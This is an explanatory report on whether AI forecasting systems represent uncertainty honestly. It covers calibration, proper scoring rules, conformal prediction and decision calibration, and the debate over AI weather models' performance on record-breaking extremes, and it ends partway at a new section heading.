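# Whether AI systems can represent forecast uncertainty honestly enough to support action under deep uncertainty

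## What would it mean for a forecast to be honest about its uncertainty?

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability that something will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a river floods this year. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and economists, epidemiologists and bookmakers make them too. AI systems now make them as well. Neural networks trained on past weather data predict the weather for the coming days, language models (the systems behind chatbots) estimate the probabilities of election results, and people use these forecasts to make plans.

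A human forecaster is honest, in the ordinary sense, when they state what they believe. The meteorologist Allan Murphy built this into a scheme that forecasters still use. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps somebody decide). *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, by Brown, quotes a passage in which Murphy called it "an extreme form of inconsistency" for forecasters to know they are unsure and leave that out.

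"Belief" is an awkward word for a machine, so this report uses three concrete criteria instead. A system can meet one of them while failing the others.

1. *The system reports what its own computation supports.* A weather model might run 50 times from slightly different starting conditions (meteorologists call the set of runs an ensemble) and produce rain in 35 of them. That supports a figure of about 70%. If the public sees 95%, or just the word "rain", something went wrong between the computation and the page.
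2. *Its probabilities match outcomes.* Suppose it rains on only half of the days on which 35 of the 50 runs are wet. Then 70% is a faithful report of a bad calculation.
3. *It says where its record stops applying.* A model may have twenty good years behind it and no day among them like the one now coming.

Averages easily hide a failure of the last kind. *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide to checking forecasts hosted by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), warns that pooling results from different conditions can mask differences in performance and skew the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. Someone facing a record flood needs to know how well past forecasts predicted floods.

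A forecast's value is separate from all three. The WMO guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high in quality but of little use to anyone. Showing that the stated uncertainty is right takes different evidence from showing that it helps someone choose.

### Calibration, sharpness and discrimination

Forecasts are *calibrated* when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *Sharpness* is how narrow or decisive the forecasts are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration depends on both forecasts and outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Forecasters can therefore be as sharp as they like just by stating narrower ranges or more extreme probabilities. *Discrimination* is how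 well the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not.

An invented town shows how the three can differ. It has three forecasters, and it rains there on 90 days out of 300. The constant forecaster gives the long-run average, a 30% chance of rain, every day. The careful forecaster sorts the days into likely wet and likely dry. The bold forecaster sorts them the same way but says rain is certain on the likely wet days and impossible on the likely dry ones.

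| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days that turned out wet | Calibrated? | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 30% on all 300 days | 90 of 300 | Yes | 0.210 |
| Careful | 80% on 100 days, 5% on 200 days | 80 of 100, 10 of 200 | Yes | 0.085 |
| Bold | 100% on 100 days, 0% on 200 days | 80 of 100, 10 of 200 | No | 0.100 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Its forecasts can't help anyone pick a day for a wedding, because they give every day the same probability. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes such forecasts as "calibrated by construction", though often lacking in sharpness. So a claim that an AI system is calibrated means little unless we also know how sharp its forecasts are.

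The bold forecaster has the opposite fault but still beats the constant one by a wide margin. An overconfident system's forecasts can contain a lot of information, so it may be worth correcting the stated probabilities instead of discarding the system.

Gneiting and his colleagues argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle (2020)* makes this principle precise for a strict form of calibration, in which outcomes follow the stated probabilities whatever the forecast is. Among forecasts calibrated in this way, the sharpest also have the lowest loss.

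Strictness matters because weaker checks are easy to pass. For a forecast of a quantity, such as temperature, the usual check records the percentile of the forecast range at which each outcome fell. Over many forecasts, the percentiles should spread evenly. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts from each of several forecasters. They found essentially even spreads for an ideal forecaster, a climatological one, and a head forecaster who assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always aims too high, another always aims too low, and the third always gives too wide a range. Every forecast the students make is wrong in a known way, but the errors almost cancel when the forecasts are pooled.

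### Why candour pays under the Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had a practical nuisance to deal with. Forecasters whose bosses graded them would work out which forecast earned the best grade and issue that one, whatever they thought the weather would do. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that leaves nothing to gain from the trick. In its modern form for a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not", averaged over all the forecasts. (Brier added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so his numbers are twice as large.)

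If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. Reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25, so being underconfident by 0.2 worsens the expected score as much as being overconfident by 0.2.

The general case takes two lines. With belief *p* and report *q*,

expected score = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
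= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term of the second line. The other term is the penalty for reporting a forecast that differs from their belief, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*.

Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. If a rule penalizes the absolute gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. Training or ranking systems on that rule would reward overconfidence.

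The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, depends only on the probability given to what actually happened, and its penalty is infinite if an event given a probability of zero occurs. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation (2025)*, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while its competitor Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

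*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows step by step that an average Brier score can also be split into three parts. The first is the variability of the events themselves, which is 0.21 in the rainy town. The second lowers the score according to how well the forecaster sorts events into groups with different frequencies, and the third raises it according to any mismatch between the stated and observed frequencies in each group. Sorting lowers the careful and the bold forecaster's scores by 0.125 each, but the bold forecaster's claims of certainty add back 0.015.

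All of this assumes that the forecaster's reward is proportional to the score, which isn't the case when only first place wins a prize. MacKay describes leading a World Cup prediction contest at the University of York with a few matches to go, and submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated in order to protect his lead. He points out that players in second or third place have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope. Developers of AI systems presumably face the same incentives when only the top place on a leaderboard counts.

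### From a probability to an action

Suppose protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. Without protection, the average loss is 100 times the probability of the loss, so protection is worth buying when that probability exceeds 0.1. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

The threshold for acting on a forecast is the user's to choose, and it varies between users. In a May 2026 preprint written with an Italian task force on natural hazards, Marzocchi and Montanari give scientists the task of supplying probabilities and decision-makers the task of choosing thresholds. According to the WMO guide, deliberately overforecasting a rare event such as airport fog may be justified when missing it would have serious consequences. This is reasonable when a forecast can only be "yes" or "no", but unnecessary when it is a probability, because the airport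 can choose to act at 5%, and an inflated number would mislead everyone else.

In the rainy town, a user who can spend 10 to avoid a loss of 100 should protect when the chance of rain is above 10%. With the constant forecasts, the user protects every day, for a total of 3,000. With the careful forecasts, the user protects on 100 days and loses 100 on each of 10 unprotected wet days, for a total of 2,000. The bold forecasts also lead to a total of 2,000, because they round 5% down to zero and both values are below 10%.

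If protection costs only 3, the threshold drops to 3%. The careful forecaster's 5% is above that, so the user protects every day, at a total cost of 900. The bold forecaster's zero leaves the user exposed on 200 days and raises the total to 1,300. The user would have paid only 900 by following the constant forecaster, whose score is far worse. Overconfidence about unlikely events harms the people who guard against them, and an average score can miss that harm.

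### What a record can check

A single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because calibration is a property of a group of forecasts. The group has to be larger than most people expect. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with one who is always off by 10 percentage points, on events that are close to even chances. The error worsens the Brier score by only 0.01 per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by about 0.1. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of scoring better over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

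Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1%, another puts it at 2%, and fifty years pass without a flood. The probability of that happening is about 61% under the first model and 36% under the second, so the record is only weak evidence for the first model over the second. Yet the second model's estimate of the yearly risk is twice as high, and the decision to build a dyke may depend on which model is right.

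Each election or war happens only once, but we can still score a forecaster over many one-off events, as the World Cup contest did with 64 matches. That score supports the next forecast only to the extent that the next question resembles the earlier ones, which we have to judge separately. A forecast for 2080 cannot be checked until long after the result could help anyone decide whether to rely on it.

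Marzocchi and Montanari reserve the word "calibration" for tests against data independent of the model. They call agreement with the data used to build the model "consistency", which a flawed model can achieve by overfitting those data. When there are few or no data, they write, only expert judgement remains.

### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Two people may both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and mean different things. One has tested her coin thousands of times. The other has a bent coin that he has never tossed, and he doesn't know which side it favors. Her uncertainty is about chance in the world, the kind specialists call *aleatory*. Much of his is ignorance, or *epistemic* uncertainty, and a hundred tosses would remove most of it.

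A single percentage does not show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Marzocchi and Montanari observe that a 15% probability of a hazard may come from several models that agree or from the average of models that differ widely. They also think the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge makes strict sense only relative to a model. A more detailed model may explain what another model treats as chance.

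In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between "risk", where the probabilities can be measured, and "uncertainty", where they cannot. An urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture involves both. The chance of drawing red is one third, which is risk in Knight's sense. The chance of drawing black is somewhere between zero and two thirds, but we have no way to tell where. A person can still name the odds at which they would bet on black, as someone who regards probability as degree of belief will object, but those odds don't show how little evidence supports them.

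*Deep uncertainty* is broader than Knight's category. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following: the model of how the system works, the probabilities of its key quantities, or how to value the outcomes.

Estimates of earthquake hazard at L'Aquila in central Italy depend on which model is used. The Italian national assessment draws on 11 earthquake models, each in several versions. Their average gives a 10% chance that the ground will shake harder than about 0.26 times the acceleration of gravity within 50 years. Marzocchi and Montanari plot the separate curves, which scatter widely around that average.

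Flood records from the Kamp River in Austria show how statistical models can disagree about probabilities. Four standard statistical curves all fit the yearly flood peaks from 1951 to 2021. Their average puts the yearly chance of a peak above 347 cubic metres per second at 1 in 500, but some curves give a higher chance and others a lower one. A flood wall that pays for itself only if the chance exceeds 1 in 500 is therefore worth building according to some curves but not others. The cost-loss rule can be applied to each curve separately, but it doesn't determine which curve to use. For this reason, some researchers would have a system report a range of probabilities, and others look for plans that work well whichever curve is right.

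People who agree on the science can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Suppose everyone along the river accepted the same probability curve, but the proposed wall would protect a town by sending water onto farmland upstream. The townspeople and the farmers could still want different things built.

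## How can a model be made to give probabilities that match outcomes?

A developer can train a model to give good probabilities, or leave the model unchanged and correct its output using a record of past forecasts. Each method guarantees something different, and only under certain conditions.

### Training on a proper score

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to lower a penalty on past cases. If the penalty is a proper score, it is lowest when the network's probabilities fit those cases. For yes-or-no events, developers usually train on the logarithmic score, which they call cross-entropy.

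A forecast of temperature or rainfall needs a score for a whole distribution. Weather modellers often use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Write *F*(*x*) for the forecast probability that the outcome is at most *x*, and *y* for the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*,

where the term 1{*x* ≥ *y*} equals 1 if *x* is at or above the outcome and 0 if it is below. At each *x*, the squared gap is the Brier score of the yes-or-no forecast "the outcome will be at most *x*". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over every possible threshold.

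For an ensemble, the same formula becomes

CRPS = (average distance from member to outcome) − ½ (average distance between two members).

If three ensemble members forecast 10, 12 and 14 °C and the temperature turns out to be 13 °C, they miss by 3, 1 and 1 degrees, an average of 1.67. Two members picked at random (possibly the same one twice) differ by 1.78 degrees on average. Subtracting half of that difference, 0.89, from the average error gives a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0.78. A single forecast of 12 °C has no spread, so its CRPS is its error of 1 degree. Without this subtraction, the best strategy would be to put every member at the middle of the distribution.

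Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, describe the CRPS as strictly proper: the best expected score goes to the distribution that generated the training data. That guarantee concerns the lowest possible score, and training may not get there. A network can also memorize its training cases. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, trained a small temperature network for eight passes through the data. Its error on a separate year was lowest after the third pass and then rose, while its error on the training data kept falling. (Mariya trained it on squared error, but the same thing can happen with any score.)

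*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody observes the true distribution. Nobody can therefore tell whether a model has reached the minimum score. A good score is a reason to expect reasonable probabilities, but someone still has to check them.

### Ensembles

Weather centres traditionally create variety in an ensemble by varying the starting conditions of a physics model, and sometimes by randomly varying the physics as well. AI models can produce it in other ways. Google DeepMind's GenCast turns random noise into a forecast, so each new noise sample produces another ensemble member. The European weather centre ECMWF trained its AI ensemble with a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

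If the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the share of members with rain is a good estimate of the probability of rain. Even then, the observed temperature falls outside the range of a nine-member ensemble 20% of the time. Nine members divide the temperature scale into ten intervals, the outcome is equally likely to land in any of them, and two of them lie beyond the coldest and warmest members. With 50 members, the figure drops to about 4%.

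Errors shared by every member of an ensemble are harder to correct. Suppose the members scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a flaw in the model shifts the whole ensemble up or down from day to day, also with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The outcome then scatters around the ensemble average with a standard deviation of about 1.4 degrees, but the members' spread is only 1 degree. If both errors follow a bell curve, a range based on that spread and meant to contain 90% of outcomes will contain about 76%. Adding members would not help, because they all have the same flaw. Combining different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

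AI models can produce large ensembles quickly, but the members still share errors. Asch and colleagues found that the ranges from three leading systems were mostly too narrow. A common check compares the ensemble's average spread with the typical error of its mean. An ensemble can pass this check even if its spread is too wide on some days and too narrow on others.

### Correcting probabilities after the fact

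The simplest way to correct the bold forecaster in the rainy town is to replace each 100% forecast with 80% and each 0% forecast with 5%, because it rained on 80% of the days forecast at 100% and 5% of the days forecast at 0%. The corrected forecasts match the careful forecaster's. This method, *histogram binning*, sorts past forecasts into bins and replaces each new forecast with the frequency of the event in its bin.

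*Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve instead, using logistic regression. It takes a raw score *s* from the model, such as the logarithm of the odds, and computes

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

with *a* and *b* chosen to fit past outcomes. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is zero, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, and 99% becomes 91%. For yes-or-no events, *temperature scaling* is the same correction with *b* fixed at zero.

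*Isotonic regression* requires only that a higher raw forecast never receives a lower corrected one, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose the event happened after 5 of 10 forecasts of 60% but only 4 of 10 forecasts of 70%. Because the higher forecast had the lower frequency, the method pools the two groups and corrects both forecasts to 45%, their combined frequency.

Binning and isotonic regression make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies if the record is long enough and conditions have not changed. Platt scaling does so only if the model's distortion follows the logistic curve, but it can work with a shorter record because it fits only two numbers. None of these corrections makes a model better at telling wet days from dry ones. Platt scaling normally keeps the forecasts in their original order, and so does isotonic regression, except that it creates some ties.

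All of these methods also apply the same correction to every subject. A model's 80% forecasts might come true 95% of the time for elections but only 65% for wars. If the record has equal numbers of each, the overall frequency is 80%, so the correction leaves both errors in place.

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to correct another model's forecasts, using 7,824 resolved questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The small model reads the question and the original forecast, then outputs a corrected one. They tested it on 1,614 later questions and report that its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from traditional correction methods.

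Dai and colleagues' system is also meant to show how firm a probability is, by giving a distribution over the probability itself. Two such distributions might both average 60%, one with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points and the other with 20. Each question resolves only once, as a yes or a no, and the logarithmic score penalizes both distributions equally, so the system can learn almost nothing about the difference from outcomes alone. Dai and colleagues supplied the missing information from the disagreement among forecasters on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket. These are sensible substitutes, but forecasters and traders can share an error, just as the members of an ensemble can.

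### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around any forecast, using only the sizes of past errors. For example, a forecaster can test a model that predicts the next day's temperature on 99 past days not used in its training, then rank the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. If the 90th smallest error is 3.2 degrees and the model predicts 21 °C for tomorrow, the 90% range runs from 17.8 to 24.2 °C.

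A counting argument justifies this range. Together, the 99 past errors and tomorrow's error make 100. If nothing distinguishes tomorrow from the other days, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error, in which case the range contains the outcome.

Statisticians call cases *exchangeable* when shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. Under that assumption, the guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives the general formula. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its ranges are wide.

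A higher guaranteed coverage requires a longer record of past errors. A range set by the largest of *n* past errors has a coverage of *n*/(*n* + 1), so a 99% range needs at least 99 past errors and a 99.9% range needs at least 999. With fewer, only an infinitely wide range meets the guarantee.

The width of the range can also vary from day to day. A developer can start with a model that predicts lower and upper limits, measure how far past outcomes fell outside or inside them, and move both limits by the amount the counting rule gives. The ranges remain narrower on days when the model predicts less variation.

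The 90% is an average over every set of 100 cases that might have come up, including different past errors. Long-run coverage varies from one set of 99 independent past errors to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

The 90% coverage is also an average over easy and hard days. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and the model's errors are always larger on stormy days than on calm ones. The 90th smallest error is then near the boundary between the two groups. The range contains the outcome on nearly every calm day and almost no stormy day, but overall coverage is still 90%.

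One remedy is to keep a separate list of errors for days with a storm in the forecast. This works for any group of days that forecasters can recognize in advance, if the record is long enough. Collecting 99 stormy days takes about 990 days of records. It doesn't work for days that merely turn out to be extreme, because forecasters can't identify them when they issue the forecast. Asch and colleagues state that the conformal guarantee does not cover such days.

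Mariya measured how unevenly misses fall by testing eight ways of building temperature ranges on a coarse global grid of 2,048 cells over 1,086 days. Methods that used each cell's own past errors came close to 90% coverage in the long run. But misses came in runs, and the day-to-day variance in the share of cells covered was roughly 3 to 10 times what it would be if the cells missed independently.

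Most of the excess came from days on which errors were large across much of the globe. Mariya tried to predict those days from the season and recent errors, which evened out the coverage somewhat but improved the ranges' score by at most 0.6%. Coverage on a single day almost never fell below 80% of the globe, but that is little help to someone who needs a forecast for one region, since the missed cells may all be there.

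### When conditions drift

Weather data aren't exchangeable, because of seasons and trends, and neither are election results. On election night in 2020, *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict the US presidential vote in each county. Eastern counties report earlier than western ones, so the early results were not a random sample of all counties. Gibbs and Candès repeated the core of the exercise on about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. The standard method's coverage fell well below 90% as the count moved from one time zone to the next.

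Their alternative, *adaptive conformal inference*, changes the target after every result. The method aims for a miss rate α, say 10%, but builds each range from a working rate α*ₜ* that it updates by the rule

α*ₜ₊₁* = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where err*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. A miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next range slightly. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss. On the election data this kept coverage near 90% throughout.

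They proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target on any sequence of data, with no assumption about how conditions change. After *T* forecasts, the gap between the actual and intended miss rates is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ),

where α₁ is the starting rate. With a 10% target and their step size, this comes to about 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 2 points after 10,000. Actual results are often much better than the bound. With a related rule that widens or narrows ensemble ranges directly, Asch and colleagues got within one point of the target in days.

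The adaptive guarantee holds on any data, but forecasts can meet it without being useful. When the working rate drops below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. When it rises above 1, the range is empty and always misses. A forecaster who gave infinite ranges nine times out of ten and empty ones otherwise would achieve 90% coverage without providing any useful information. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the standard one for a related reason: it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream of forecasts.

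The method also can't react to a change until the change has produced misses. Suppose conditions shift so abruptly that every new error is larger than any on the list, and the list stays fixed. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, so it takes 23 misses in a row to bring the rate from 10% to below zero. Larger steps shorten the delay but make the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide.

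Gibbs and Candès also tested the method on stock prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The standard method failed there, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%. But they averaged coverage over about 500 trading days. Ten misses in a row at the start of a crash would lower the average by only about two points, even though they would matter to investors relying on those ranges.

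Late results add to the delay. A model that issues a ten-day forecast every day will have issued nine more before the outcome of the first is known. A river's yearly peak gives only one outcome a year, so 23 misses would take 23 years.

### Calibration for a decision

In the rainy town, a user who could spend 10 to avoid a loss of 100 paid 2,000 in total with either the careful or the bold forecasts, but only the careful forecasts would have led the user to expect that total. Under the bold forecasts, the user would budget 1,000 for protection on the 100 days of "certain" rain and nothing for the other 200 days. The careful forecasts add an expected loss of 5 on each of those 200 days, which brings the budget to 2,000.

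Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call forecasts *decision-calibrated* for a set of users if the average loss computed from the forecasts equals the average loss that occurs. This must hold for each user's loss function and for each decision rule that would be best for some user in the set. Users can then predict the average loss from their decisions. They also can't do better, on average, by acting on the forecasts as if they had another user's loss function.

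For yes-or-no events, ordinary calibration is enough to give any user the two benefits that *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls "no surprises" and "no regrets". As the number of possible outcomes grows, full calibration quickly becomes impractical to check. A model that assigns probabilities to seven skin conditions, rounded to the nearest 10%, can produce 8,008 different forecasts, and checking its calibration would require a large group of patients for each one.

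Zhao and colleagues simplified the problem by limiting the number of actions. A hospital that only decides whether to treat needs the forecasts to be right on average among the patients it treats and among those it doesn't. Hospitals with different costs will divide the patients differently, so the correction has to work for every such division. Their algorithm finds the division with the largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies, shifts the forecasts in each group to close the gap, and repeats.

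In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied before the correction, and nearly matched them afterwards. The correction improved decisions only slightly, and its main benefit was that the hospital knew what losses to expect.

Decision calibration's guarantee holds only on average across patients, and Zhao and colleagues warn against presenting it to any one patient as a promise. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) argues that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. The original experiments used an approximate search.

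General-purpose scores also contain assumptions about users, and Schneider and colleagues worked these out for several common scores. Suppose each user acts when the forecast probability is above their threshold *c*, and losses are scaled so that a false alarm counts as *c* and a missed event as 1 − *c*. If the event happens after a forecast of *q*, users with thresholds of *q* or higher did not act. Adding up their losses over all thresholds with equal weight, then doubling the total, gives (1 − *q*)², which is the Brier score when the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the same calculation for the users who acted needlessly gives the Brier score for that case, *q*².

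The Brier score gives the same weight to someone who acts when the probability reaches 2% as to someone who acts at 50%. The logarithmic score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Neither weighting is likely to match the thresholds of the people who use a particular forecast. Expected calibration error, a commonly used measure that averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not correspond to any weighting of these users. A forecaster who always states a town's long-run frequency of rain gets a perfect score of zero on it.

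Which weather model a farmer should pick can depend on the crop, even when the models have similar forecast scores. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI ensemble with ECMWF's physics-based one on European temperatures in 2021. Their CRPS values were similar fifteen days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated growers deciding whether to protect plants from frost. The gap between expected and actual cost was up to 19% smaller with the AI model for hardy plants, but up to 15% larger for sensitive ones. They invented the cost functions because they found no published ones, so the percentages are illustrative.

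In *Decision-Oriented Uncertainty Quantification for Risk Control in Earth System Spatiotemporal Foundation Models*, Lu, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should directly correct the estimated loss from each action. Their system calculates the loss from an action in each member of an ensemble, averages the results, and adjusts the average with a trained network. It then adds a conformal margin based on past errors in the estimated losses rather than past errors in the weather forecasts.

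Tests of the new system covered rain warnings, heatwave response and reserves for renewable energy. Ordinary conformal ranges contained 90.1% of weather outcomes, but the matching limits on losses held in only 84.9% of cases. When those forecasts implied a loss of 0.30 on the paper's scale, the actual average was 0.425. With the new system, the limits on losses held in 90.2% of cases, and the share of missed events fell from 14.2% to 9.1%.

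One of their cases is a marine heatwave off Japan, where the sea warmed to as much as 2.3 °C above normal but the ensemble average reached only 1.6 °C. Before correction, the loss was slightly lower for extra monitoring (0.18) than for a severe warning (0.20). Past errors had led to larger losses for monitoring, so the correction raised its figure to 0.24, and the system chose the warning. The researchers set the costs themselves and have not yet tested the system with working forecasters. Its guarantee also depends on cases being exchangeable, and in a test on unusually extreme weather, the coverage of losses dropped to 87.6%.

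Taking a forecast at face value is the user's best policy if the forecast is fully calibrated, but few are. For partially calibrated forecasts, *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proposes that users make more cautious choices that still use whatever calibration the forecasts have.

These methods all estimate the size of future errors from past cases, and there may be too few past cases of rare events. The record for the Kamp River contains 71 yearly peaks, which is too few for a finite 99% conformal limit. To set a limit that the river exceeds in only one year in 500, without assuming a shape for the distribution of peaks, would take 499 yearly peaks from a river whose behavior had not changed.

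## Do AI weather forecasts stay reliable in record-breaking extremes?

Weather is the best-tested case of AI forecasting because weather centres score forecasts daily against the actual weather at every point on the map. AI models do well by these scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the main single forecast from the European centre ECMWF on 90% of 1,380 measures. DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

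Those scores average over the whole globe and every day of the test, so they are weak evidence of how a model does on record-breaking days, when the weather at a location goes beyond anything in the model's training data for that location. Researchers disagree about how well AI models do on such days, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they score the forecasts.

### One best estimate or many possible ones

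Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics model. *Deterministic* models such as GraphCast output a single value for each place and time, and developers often train them to minimize squared error. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

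Suppose a town's heat record is 40 °C, and on days like tomorrow the temperature is equally likely to reach 35, 37, 39 or 41 °C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 38 °C. A deterministic model perfectly trained to minimize that error would forecast 38 °C on every such day and never forecast a record, even though one in four of these days would set one. In a good ensemble, a quarter of the members would exceed 40 °C.

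GenCast produces its ensemble by *diffusion*, a method that image generators also use. During training, the network learns to remove random noise added to real weather maps, given the weather that came before. For each ensemble member, it starts from fresh noise and removes it in steps until a plausible map of the coming weather remains. It then uses that map to generate the next one, and repeats this until the forecast reaches 15 days.

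WeatherNext 2, also from Google DeepMind, produces varied forecasts in a different way. Its developers trained it on the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards ensembles that are close to the outcome and have enough spread. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's research name, FGN, and explains that it combines four separately trained networks. Learned random changes inside each network produce further ensemble members.

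ECMWF announced in 2025 that its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, had become operational, and Chalumeau and colleagues describe AI models as entering trials for cyclone forecasting. Researchers also use "operational" for a version of GenCast that starts from the data available to forecasters in real time, even if no weather service issues its forecasts.

### The evidence that AI models underestimate records

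In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month in each land cell of a global grid. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighboring cells.

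They then compared three deterministic AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics run. Most of the AI models were more accurate over all days, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days.

The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The three models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement between them would have been little reason to trust a forecast.

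Zhang and colleagues think the reason is extrapolation. The equations in a physics model still hold when the temperature passes an old maximum, but a neural network has only learned patterns from the weather in its training data. They expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble because they learn from the same data, and they recommended running physics and AI models side by side. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events.

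### What averaging explains

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply that Zhang and colleagues' comparison was unfair because it mistook a difference between two kinds of forecast for a difference in quality. A model trained on squared error estimates an average, so it has to dampen extremes. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, and it can overshoot a record or miss it.

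Averaging also explains the apparent ceiling. In the town above, the fixed forecast of 38 °C is too low by an average of 2 degrees on days hotter than 38 °C, and by an average of 3 degrees on days hotter than 40 °C. The shortfall grows as we select hotter days, even though the forecast is the best possible single value. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general form in *Beyond the record* and conclude that a growing shortfall alone isn't evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

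But averaging can't be the whole explanation, because HRES had smaller errors on the record days. In the town, a simulation that picked one of the four temperatures at random would do worse than the fixed forecast of 38 even on the 41-degree days, with an average squared error of 14 against 9. Either HRES had better information about the record days than the AI models did, or it forecast more extreme temperatures than its information justified, and a score limited to record days did not penalize that.

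### The forecaster's dilemma

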